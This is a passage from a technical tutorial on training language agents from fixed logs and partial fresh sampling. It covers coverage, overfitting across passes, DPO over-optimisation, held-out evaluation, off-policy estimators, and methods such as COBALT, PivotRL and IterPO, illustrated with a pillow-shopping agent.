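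A rollout tree can improve coverage more directly, because it adds new actions in states the log already contains. In the page-two example, suppose the developer branches on the results page so that half of the continuations go to page two. The action ratio on the results page falls from 10 to 2, and every later state ratio also falls by a factor of 5. The coverage coefficient drops from 100 to 20. If the developer also branches on page two so that half of the continuations open the right pillow, the coefficient drops to 8.

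These gains apply only below the forks. If the right pillow appears only after a search for "cushion" and no branch made that search, the coefficient is still infinite, however many branches the tree has elsewhere. Building a complete tree is impractical, because three choices at each of 15 steps would give 14 million paths, and even those would include only actions that a person or model proposed.

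Developers can also remove useful states while trying to save work. QLASS stops expanding branches that have zero reward, and filtered SFT discards failed attempts. Both leave out much of what happens after a mistake, even though the trained agent will make mistakes too. A branch where the agent opens the blankets page, goes back and buys the right pillow is more useful for learning to recover than one where it goes straight to the pillow.

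One way to record such recoveries is to have an expert take over after the agent makes a mistake. In the software experiments with expert takeovers, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 1,922 trajectories, half of them begun by the student and finished by the expert, solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 trajectories made entirely by the expert gave 36.0%. In a comparison of takeover points, takeovers in the first 6 steps gave 31.0% and those after step 15 gave 32.6%. Later takeovers start from states that have had more time to drift, but a difference of 8 tasks out of 500 could be chance.

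Chen and colleagues similarly found that expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good offline performance on control tasks. Adding data from agents that explored for the sake of exploring, or a small amount of fresh interaction, reduced the performance losses. They recommend collecting exploratory data alongside expert demonstrations. For a language agent, this could mean branching off a trajectory with an unlikely action, then trying to finish the task from there. Many of these attempts would fail, but they would add states to the log that the trained agent may later reach by accident.

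## Why does repeated training on one log overfit, and how is it detected?

An agent overfits when further training improves its results on the logged tasks, or lowers the training loss, without improving its results on new tasks. For example, it might learn to click the third product whenever it gets one particular pillow request, instead of checking sizes and prices. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help the agent with other requests.

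A developer can tell overfitting from distribution shift by testing the agent on recorded attempts at tasks left out of training. If the agent chooses well in the training states but badly in the held-out ones, it has overfitted. If it chooses well in both but fails when it acts on its own, its actions have probably taken it to states that are not in the log, which is distribution shift. Recording more attempts by the same behaviour policy would reduce overfitting, but would not help much with states that policy never reaches.

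### How many passes are too many?

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) compared different numbers of training passes on web tasks. They built a simulated encyclopedia, news site and shop, each in six versions that imitate web designs from different periods. They trained three models with SFT on GPT-5's successful attempts, then ran each model three times on 103 new goals in the sixth version.

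| Model | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.4% | 38.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 20.1% | 26.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.4% | 27.5% | 25.2% |

All three models did best after three passes, and Ishmam and Marino attribute the later decline to mild overfitting. Only the first model's decline is large, and the other two could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks scores on the training tasks, which would show whether the extra passes still helped there.

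Other kinds of training tolerate far more repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions, using the same number of weight updates in each run. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on maths and science benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200. Among other things, repetition taught the model to finish its answers. It finished about 89% of them after 32 passes, but only 24% after a single pass.

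Smaller models may peak after fewer passes. In the same experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 29.1% with 8 passes and fell to 12.4% with 128. Because the number of updates was fixed, the 128-pass run used only 400 examples, compared with 6,400 for the 8-pass run, so the fall reflects less varied data as well as more repetition.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reused each maths problem up to 25 times without a significant loss of performance, but found clear overfitting at 100. The training used online GRPO, so the model wrote new solutions each time a problem was repeated. A fixed log also repeats the actions and web pages, so overfitting may start after fewer repeats.

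The number of useful passes also depends on the size of the log. In pretraining experiments, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the first few passes are worth about as much as fresh data, and that the number of worthwhile passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Three passes is a sensible starting point for a web agent, but the best number may differ for logs of other sizes.

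### Many leaves, few independent examples

A log of 1,000 trajectories can contain far less information than 1,000 independent attempts. Suppose the log consists of 125 trees of eight trajectories each, and all the trajectories in a tree share an opening search. Half of the searches lead to the right purchase 90% of the time, and the other half lead to it 10% of the time.

Let $p$ be the success rate after a given search and $\bar p$ its average, here 0.5. Two leaves in the same tree depend on the same search, so their outcomes have a correlation of

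$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 0.64$$

With $K$ trees of $m$ leaves, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average outcome by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1+7\times 0.64} \approx 182$$

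Adding leaves to the existing $K$ trees barely raises $n_{\text{eff}}$, because it cannot exceed $K/\rho \approx 195$. Ten times as many leaves per tree would raise it to 194, while 25 more trees of the original size would raise it to 219.

This calculation applies to the average success rate, and so to what an agent can learn from the log about opening searches. The same tree can still provide a lot of data on later decisions.

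If the developer counts a shared step once per leaf, three passes through the log train the agent on each opening search 24 times. The agent may memorise the openings while it is still learning the endings.

Attempts on one website are correlated in a similar way. Ishmam and Marino prove a bound for training on $k$ randomly chosen versions of a site with $M$ examples from each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on a new version exceeds the training loss by at most

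$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $|\Theta|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. More examples from the same version shrink only the first term, while more versions shrink both. The constants are enormous for a real network, so the bound shows which kind of data helps but not how much.

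Their experiments support this. After training on the first version alone, Qwen3-4B solved 12.9% of the new goals on the sixth version, compared with 23.0% before training. After training on the first five versions, it solved 29.7%. The five-version log was also about five times as large, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

### Branches that were only lucky

Choosing the best branches from a tree adds another error. Suppose the agent tries eight actions on a results page, each action leads to success half the time, and each gets four rollouts. One action succeeds in all four with probability $1/16$. The probability that at least one of the eight does so is

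$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^8 \approx 0.40$$

On average, the best-looking action has a measured success rate of 84%, but its true rate is 50%. If the developer labels that action as preferred and trains on it, the agent learns a baseless preference, and more passes through the log only strengthen it.

Khomich and colleagues encountered a related problem when they used a few trial rollouts to decide where to branch. In two control tasks with sparse or uneven rewards, the values from these rollouts were too unreliable for making that decision.

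Held-out rollouts correct the estimate. The developer chooses the action with the best results in its first four rollouts, runs it four more times, and estimates its value from the new results alone. In the example, the new results average 50%. If the environment is no longer available, the developer can choose an action using two of each action's stored rollouts and score it with the other two. This also gives an average of 50%, but a better action is harder to identify from only two rollouts.

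Shrinkage needs no extra rollouts. It pulls each measured rate toward the average $\bar p$ of all the actions:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{successes} + c\,\bar p}{n + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\tau^2} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the actions' true success rates. If the true rates vary around 0.5 with $\tau = 0.2$, then $c = 5.25$, and four successes in four rollouts give an estimate of 0.72 instead of 1. If all the actions are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate becomes 0.5.

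Shrinkage preserves the order of actions that have the same number of rollouts, but it reduces their influence in a method that weights actions by value. It can change the order when the numbers of rollouts differ. For example, two successes in two rollouts give 0.64, while 12 in 16 give 0.69. The developer has to estimate $\tau$ from many states, because the eight actions on one page provide little information about it.

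### When a preference loss goes too far

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected actions, measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each action a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred action to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The margin rises from zero to

$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.10} \approx 3.9$$

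With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 while the total probability of actions outside the pair rises from 80% to about 95%. The falling loss makes training appear to be working, but the pair contains no information about those other actions, which may include buying the wrong pillow.

Researchers documented the resulting decline in chat models in 2024. Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and two related methods got worse once they had moved far enough from their reference model, as described in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Tang and colleagues found the same decline in online training, though it was smaller than in offline training.

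Nguyen and colleagues trace the difference to the part of the loss that should keep the model near its reference. Early in training, the loss is roughly a reward for a larger margin plus a penalty on the margin's square. If the current model wrote both answers, the penalty has the same average effect as a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference. If an older model wrote them, the penalty limits changes only for answers in the log, and part of its gradient lowers the probability of both answers. This effect gets stronger as the model moves away.

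Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$. A cap keeps a few large weights from dominating. In the example above, $w = 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, so the pair has almost no further influence. The method acts as a form of early stopping for each pair.

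Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. On a dataset of conversations, GPT-4 rated IS-DPO's answers above the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, and DPO's 71.1% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, above DPO's 5.8% but below another method's 6.9%.

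These tests used single answers, not agent trajectories. On long trajectories, a weight that multiplies the ratios of two whole attempts could approach zero after a few updates and stop training too soon. Weights for single actions at a fork would be less extreme. Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO adds an SFT term, which is simpler. However, DPO with such a term still declined in the summarisation test when the penalty was weak.

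### What to hold out

Splitting a log randomly by step hides overfitting. If 80% of the steps in a 15-step purchase go into training, the agent will be tested on a request and many pages it has already trained on. The histories of later training steps also contain the test actions. A developer should therefore keep all attempts at a task, including every branch of its tree, on the same side of the split. The same applies to requests that share a right answer.

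A split by task, like the one the ENVS team used, measures performance on new tasks in familiar software. To measure performance in unfamiliar software, the developer has to hold out whole websites or applications. In TimeWarp, for example, Qwen3-4B trained on the first version alone solved 23.0% of the new goals on that version but only 9.7% on the fifth.

A more specific test is to change the interface but keep the task the same. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed the agent's actions in 16 environments, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols. It kept the description of what each action does, so an agent that reads the instructions can still complete the task. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores before and after SFT on recorded trajectories. Scores for the two kinds of renaming are averaged.

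| Environment | Original names, before SFT | Original names, after SFT | New names, before SFT | New names, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |

On WebShop, the trained model keeps most of its improvement when the actions are renamed. On ScienceWorld, renaming reduces the gain from 26 points to 10. On ALFWorld, the trained model does worse than the untrained one after the names change. Some trained agents kept using old names even after the environment rejected them, for example writing "click" when the only valid actions were "find" and "press".

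Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names for each action and measured how often they chose the old one. This test can miss an agent's dependence on the old names. AgentLM-70B, an older trained agent, used the two names about equally on WebShop, but its score there fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names and to zero when symbols did. On ALFWorld it chose the old names much more often, yet its score fell only from 50 to 45 with synonyms and 35 with symbols. Removing the old names is therefore a better test of whether an agent depends on them.

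Developers can also train on altered interfaces, but then they need to test on different alterations, because the agent might overfit to one way of renaming tools. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents on tool lists with new labels, shuffled orders and faulty copies of tools, and keeps a separate set of changes for testing.

### When to stop training

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data, before further training makes the model worse. That checkpoint is usually chosen by its loss on held-out examples, but this loss can be misleading. Kopiczko and colleagues found that it rose substantially while benchmark accuracy improved. A model can get better at solving problems even as it becomes less likely to reproduce someone else's solution. Similarly, a loss based on recorded clicks would penalize an agent that finds the right pillow by a different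 route.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training data correctly. This method needs no held-out data, but it was slightly late for their smallest model, which performed best at 96.1% token accuracy on the training data and had already become worse by the time it reached 99.9%.

Running each checkpoint in the environment detects overfitting more reliably, if the test covers enough conditions. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes and tested every checkpoint. On database tasks, the score with the original action names rose early while the score with new names fell. Later passes narrowed the gap. A developer who tested only the original names could have chosen one of the checkpoints more sensitive to renaming.

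To choose the number of passes, Ishmam and Marino compared one, three and five by live evaluation on the sixth version of their sites. They used three for their main experiments. The scores in that comparison match their main results for the sixth version, so they appear to have used the same tasks for both. With 309 attempts per checkpoint, chance could make the best of three equally good checkpoints score about 2 points too high. A separate set of tasks, used only for the final result, would avoid this.

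One paper can't establish how common the practice is, but it shows that an agent can learn from a fixed log and still depend on the environment, because choosing which weights to keep requires interaction even though updating them doesn't. Evaluation runs should therefore count toward the resources used in offline training, and a developer who can't safely run an unfinished agent can't choose checkpoints this way.

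### Can the log itself test a new agent?

Off-policy evaluation uses attempts made by one policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. The simplest method applies the importance weighting described earlier to a finished policy. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of attempts, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards but introduces some bias.

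The doubly robust estimator adds a critic. It starts from the critic's prediction and uses the recorded results to correct it. Working backwards from the end of an attempt, with $D_{T+1} = 0$, it computes

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's value for an action and $\hat V$ is its average over the new policy's choices. The mean of $D_1$ over all attempts is the final estimate. It is correct on average if either the action ratios or the critic's values are correct.

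Take the earlier results page, where opening the first product succeeds 75% of the time and going to the next page succeeds 25% of the time. The behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy chooses each half the time, so its true value is 0.50. Suppose the critic wrongly estimates the two success rates at 0.70 and 0.40, which gives 0.55 for the new policy. The average correction is

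$$0.9\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}(0.75-0.70) + 0.1\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}(0.25-0.40) = -0.05$$

which brings the estimate back to 0.50. The weights multiply only the critic's errors, so a good critic makes the estimate less noisy than importance weighting. But on a long task, the correction at each step also carries the ratios of all the steps before it. Even a small error late in the task can then get an enormous weight.

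Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested these estimators on logs from four agent benchmarks. They made weaker versions of each agent by replacing 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether each estimator ranked the versions in the same order as live runs did. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. The table covers six combinations of benchmark and agent.

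| Estimator | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Importance weighting, divided by the sum of weights | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Critic alone (fitted Q evaluation) | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 |

The standard estimators failed even though Liu and colleagues gave the weighted ones the behaviour policy's true probabilities, which developers often lack. On ALFWorld, the new and old policies' probabilities for a trajectory differed by a factor of up to $e^{35}$, or about $10^{15}$. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate in range, but a single trajectory then determines nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues attribute some of this normalised version's positive correlations to rounding errors.

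The paper's own method, ADWM, avoids importance weights. It trains a model on the log to predict a compressed form of the next observation, then lets the new agent act in this simulated environment and predicts its rewards. ADWM ranked the agents well, but the test was fairly easy, because an agent that acts at random half the time is usually much worse than one that never does. Checkpoints after three and five passes over the log are harder to rank, since they may differ by only 2 points. Five of the six combinations also had only five versions to rank, and for one on ALFWorld the 95% confidence interval ran from $-0.91$ to $+1.00$.

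ADWM's correlations also measure only how well it ranks the agents, so they don't show whether its estimated success rates are accurate enough to decide if an agent is ready for use. Liu and colleagues suggest using ADWM to narrow down the candidates, then doing a small number of live runs on the best ones and those hardest to tell apart.

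## How much fresh sampling does a log need?

A few live runs can improve training as well as testing, even without full online RL. One compromise keeps the recorded histories but samples new actions at the end of each. Another trains on a fixed log for a while, then collects a new log with the updated policy.

### One new program per recorded history

COBALT, by Chen and colleagues, trains programming agents by sampling new actions at recorded states. The model writes a program, the environment runs it and returns one test the program failed, and the model tries again. The reward depends on hidden tests.

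A reference model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three programs per attempt. Chen and colleagues keep only attempts that contain at least one correct program. They drop problems that the reference model always solved with its first program, and choose at most four attempts per remaining problem so that the rewards vary as much as possible. They then cut these attempts before each program to get the training prefixes.

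During training, the current model reads a prefix and writes 16 versions of the next program. The environment runs each version, and GRPO compares the rewards. The attempt then stops, even if all 16 programs are wrong. These programs can run in parallel because they don't depend on each other, whereas in an online rollout the model has to write, run and revise several programs in sequence. Returning to a recorded state is also easy in programming tasks, because every program runs from scratch.

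### Why one step can be enough

Ignoring later turns is reasonable if a bad program does little harm to the ones after it. Chen and colleagues take this idea from Jain and colleagues, who call a task one-step recoverable if every action in every state satisfies

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0, \qquad A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where the values are those of the best policy and each step earns between 0 and 1. A mistake then costs at most one step's reward. This is the bound of Ross and colleagues on recoverable mistakes, with $u = 1$. In programming, an ideal agent can write the right program next whatever it wrote before, so

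$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

COBALT needs this equation, which is a stronger condition than the definition. In WebShop, a whole attempt earns at most 1, so even an irreversible wrong purchase has an advantage of at least $-1$ and satisfies the definition. But the equation fails in WebShop because a click can affect rewards that arrive many steps later. Real models also fall short of the ideal agent, since a misleading first program can make their later ones worse. Keeping only attempts with a correct program is meant to reduce that problem.

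The prefixes come from the reference model, so they drift out of date as training changes the policy. Let $J$ be the average reward per turn when the model makes its own attempts, and $J_{\text{step}}$ the average on recorded prefixes. The two are equal for the reference model. Suppose no allowed policy has a KL divergence of more than $\eta$ from the reference model in any state. Over $T$ turns, $J$ and $J_{\text{step}}$ can then differ by at most $\sqrt2\,(T+1)\sqrt\eta$. Choosing the best policy by $J_{\text{step}}$ instead of $J$ therefore loses at most twice that:

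$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le 2\sqrt2\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}$$

where $\pi_1$ maximises $J$ and $\pi_2$ maximises $J_{\text{step}}$. With $\eta = 0.0005$, the bound is 0.25 for three turns and 0.57 for eight, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues measured a KL loss below 0.0005 throughout training, but this is an average, and the theorem needs the largest divergence in any state. If the average is per token, as in most GRPO code, the divergence over a 6,000-token response could reach 3. The bound would then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The proof supports keeping updates small, but it doesn't use recoverability, so it doesn't explain why programming should suit the method better than shopping.

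### What COBALT gained

The table shows the percentage of attempts that had a correct program after eight revisions on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. The reference models are the same base models trained with ordinary RL on single programs.

| Base model | Before training | Reference model | COBALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 22.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 |

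COBALT improved the base models by 9.0 and 6.2 points. The trained models scored about 4 points higher than the models that produced the logs, a difference of 7 of the 175 problems. They kept improving over all eight revisions, although no attempt in the logs had more than three programs. Training also made them more likely to follow incorrect test results.

Chen and colleagues also grouped 250 other problems by how many of the reference model's 16 attempts contained a correct program. The scores are for Qwen3.

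| Attempts with a correct program | Reference model | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 25–50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 50–75% | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| Over 75% | 87.4 | 92.6 |

The method helped most on problems that the reference model sometimes solved. It more than tripled the score on the hardest group, but the agent still failed more than nine times in ten there. All four rows test the same trained model, so they don't show what would happen with a log from a weaker reference model.

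How COBALT compares with online RL is less clear. After three revisions on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 scored 34.9% with COBALT, 30.5% with multi-turn GRPO and 33.1% with VeRPO, another online method. But the online scores come from a different team, which used different training problems and settings. That team's models were already ahead on the first program, scoring 28.4% and 29.1% compared with 26.8% for COBALT. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as controlled. Their timing estimate implies that COBALT used about a third as much GPU time per training example as VeRPO, but it leaves out the time spent collecting the log and compares runs on different hardware.

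### Choosing which steps to sample

*PivotRL* (2026) applies the same idea to expert demonstrations and is more selective about which steps to sample from. It builds on a simple method that picks random steps from the demonstrations, has the current model propose actions there, and rewards only exact matches with the expert. That simple method scored 57.3% on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, slightly below the 58.4% from SFT on the same data.

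One cause was wasted sampling, because at 71% of randomly chosen steps the sampled actions all succeeded or all failed, so every GRPO advantage at those steps was zero. The other cause was that exact matching gives no reward to a search that is worded differently but works just as well.

PivotRL therefore tests the recorded steps before training. A frozen copy of the starting model proposes several actions at each step, and a verifier scores them. PivotRL keeps the steps with mixed results and a low average score. The paper proves that for rewards of 0 or 1, the strength of the update is proportional to

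$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an acceptable action. This is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.98$. In the second case, only 28% of groups of 16 actions would contain a failure at all.

During training, PivotRL rewards any action that the verifier accepts as equivalent to the expert's. For terminal commands, the verifier combines a format check, text similarity and a language model's judgement. For software engineering, it checks only whether the agent chose the same tool as the expert.

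Accepting actions equivalent to the expert's avoids a weakness of Agentic-DPO, which can reject a good action merely because the expert did something else. In the earlier example, the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, an equally good alternative 0.4 and a mistake 0.1. With a reward of 1 for either good action, 0 for the mistake and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda = 0.5$, the best policy multiplies both good probabilities by $e^2$ and then rescales all three to 0.547, 0.438 and 0.015. The mistake becomes much less likely, while the two good actions keep their original ratio. This works only if the verifier marks the alternative as good.

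### Where PivotRL won and lost

PivotRL and SFT started from the same 30-billion-parameter model and used the same demonstrations, with separate training for each benchmark. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

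SFT clearly outperformed PivotRL on SWE-Bench Verified, possibly because PivotRL's verifier gives full reward for opening the editor even if the edit is useless, while SFT also trains the model on the contents of the edit. On τ²-Bench, PivotRL's lead came from the airline and retail tasks. SFT scored higher than PivotRL on the telecom tasks, 65.8% to 63.7%.

On SWE-Bench, PivotRL can also be compared with end-to-end RL, in which the agent makes full attempts throughout training. Both methods started from the same model and used the same number of compute nodes. PivotRL reached 32.7% after generating about 133,000 actions, while end-to-end RL needed about 542,000 actions and 5.5 times as long to reach the same score. The comparison stops at PivotRL's best score, so it doesn't show how much more end-to-end RL could have improved.

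The count of 133,000 also leaves out the actions sampled to test steps before training. The filter kept 87,718 steps for this benchmark, and finding mixed results at a step takes at least two actions, so the tests required at least 175,000 more actions. Including them reduces PivotRL's advantage from a factor of four to at most 1.8. But training had used only about 8,300 of the kept steps by that point, so a developer could have tested far fewer.

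On τ²-Bench, PivotRL scored 59.7% without the filter, 4.1 points lower than with it. Requiring exact matches as well reduced the score to 57.3%. This last version lacks both the filter and the flexible reward, although the paper presents its score as the effect of removing the flexible reward. Nobody tested the filter with exact matching, so we only know the flexible reward's separate effect on unfiltered steps, where it added 2.3 points.

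PivotRL's largest advantage was in preserving other abilities. Across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, translation and similar skills, SFT lowered the average score by 9.83 points and PivotRL raised it by 0.21. (The paper's introduction gives SFT's loss as 9.48, but the tables support 9.83.) Most of the loss came from SFT on terminal tasks, which cut the score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 86.0% to 21.6%. SFT lowered the average by 4.0 points when trained on τ²-Bench data and by 5.5 when trained on SWE-Bench data. PivotRL did not lower the score on any of the eight benchmarks by more than 3.1 points.

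NVIDIA used PivotRL to train Nemotron-3-Super. The model's SWE-Bench score rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the training stage that included PivotRL, but that stage also included other kinds of RL, so the rise doesn't measure PivotRL's contribution.

### Scoring the future without running it

A score for one action can leave out its later consequences. Suppose the shopping agent is on a product page, and there is a 60% chance that the pillow is the right size. Buying immediately earns 0.6 on average. Checking the size earns nothing at that step but makes a successful purchase much more likely. An agent trained only on immediate rewards would learn to buy without checking.

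*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) introduces IterPO, a method designed for conversational agents, whose developers can't ask real customers to take part in every training step. The developer deploys the current policy for a period, records complete conversations, and trains a critic $Q^\pi$ to predict the eventual return from each reply. GRPO then samples new replies at the recorded states and uses the critic's predictions in place of the immediate reward. The developer deploys the improved policy and repeats the process.

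The justification is a standard result in reinforcement learning. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's in every state, following the new policy for one turn and then returning to the old one can't reduce the expected return. Repeating the argument turn by turn shows that following the new policy at every turn can't reduce it either. In practice, the critic makes errors and the log covers only some states, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

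In six simulated negotiation tasks, IterPO outperformed single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several rounds. Jiang and colleagues return to deployment because repeated improvement against one log soon pushes the policy toward replies that the log doesn't cover. They warn that a nearly deterministic policy gives the critic too few different replies to learn from. They suggest varying the agent's tone or reply length during collection, though the critic then has to correct for data from a different policy.

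### How often to refresh the log

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues on single responses are still the cleanest comparison of refresh rates. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1 8B. Math500 and NuminaMath measure accuracy on math problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the model's answers to a baseline's.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
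|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 |

On mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates was enough to match online training, with remaining differences on Math500 about the size of the standard errors. Instruction following needed more frequent refreshes, and the gain over offline training was much larger, at about 20 points. That experiment had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates were already a full pass through the data.

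Fresh responses may not explain the whole improvement, because in some of these runs Lanchantin and colleagues also updated DPO's reference model at each refresh. In online training on mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made responses collapse to a very short length and lowered the reward.

More refreshes can stop helping if the total amount of data is fixed. *PolicyLong* (2026), a study of training on long texts, split a fixed number of training tokens into one to five stages and updated the data at each stage. Going from one stage to two added 1.18 points. A third and fourth stage helped further, but a fifth did not, perhaps because each stage then had too little data.

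Refreshing also costs more if the developer restarts training each time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that collects a new portion of data with the latest policy, then retrains from the original model on everything collected so far. With $K$ equal portions, the developer processes

$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+K}{K} = \frac{K+1}{2}$$

times as much data as in a single offline run. Four portions require 2.5 times as much training, even though the amount of collected data is unchanged.

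### Why new data can be worth more than old

In the earlier page-two example, about 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts follow the whole path to the right pillow. Suppose training on them raises the probabilities of the three actions on that path from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. About 120 of the next 1,000 attempts would then follow the path, and the coverage coefficient would fall from 100 to about 8.

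Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for DPO on single responses. Their model is simple, with fixed features and noisy but unbiased preferences. Let $C$ measure how poorly policies within a distance $R$ of the target can cover it, where distance means the difference between their parameters. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the target takes

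$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{refreshed}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

preference pairs. With $C = 20{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 2 million and 92,000. Offline learning pays for poor coverage throughout, because every pair comes from the starting policy. With refreshes, each policy covers the target better than the last, so its data is more informative.

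The result requires each batch to contain at least about $C$ pairs. With smaller batches, the next policy may not improve. Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

They show that two rounds can be enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen to be as informative as possible. The number of pairs then doesn't depend on $C$, and the developer can prepare the fixed half in advance. But choosing that set requires a calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is hard when a response can be almost any text.

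Fresh data doesn't guarantee better coverage, however. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a basic policy gradient can make the best response much rarer while the average reward rises. A small example shows how this begins. Using WebShop's partial credit, suppose the agent buys the right pillow 10% of the time for a reward of 1, a similar one 80% of the time for 0.9, and nothing 10% of the time for 0. If each outcome has its own parameter, the gradient changes that parameter in proportion to

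$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

where $J = 0.82$ is the average reward. The changes are 0.018 for the right pillow, 0.064 for the similar one and $-0.082$ for no purchase. After one update of that size, the average reward is 0.83, but the probability of the right pillow has fallen to 9.7%. The similar pillow gained more because the agent already chose it so often.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six and becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. A KL penalty tied to the starting model doesn't prevent that drop, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty allows the drop. They instead use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy, so that many small, safe changes add up to a large one.

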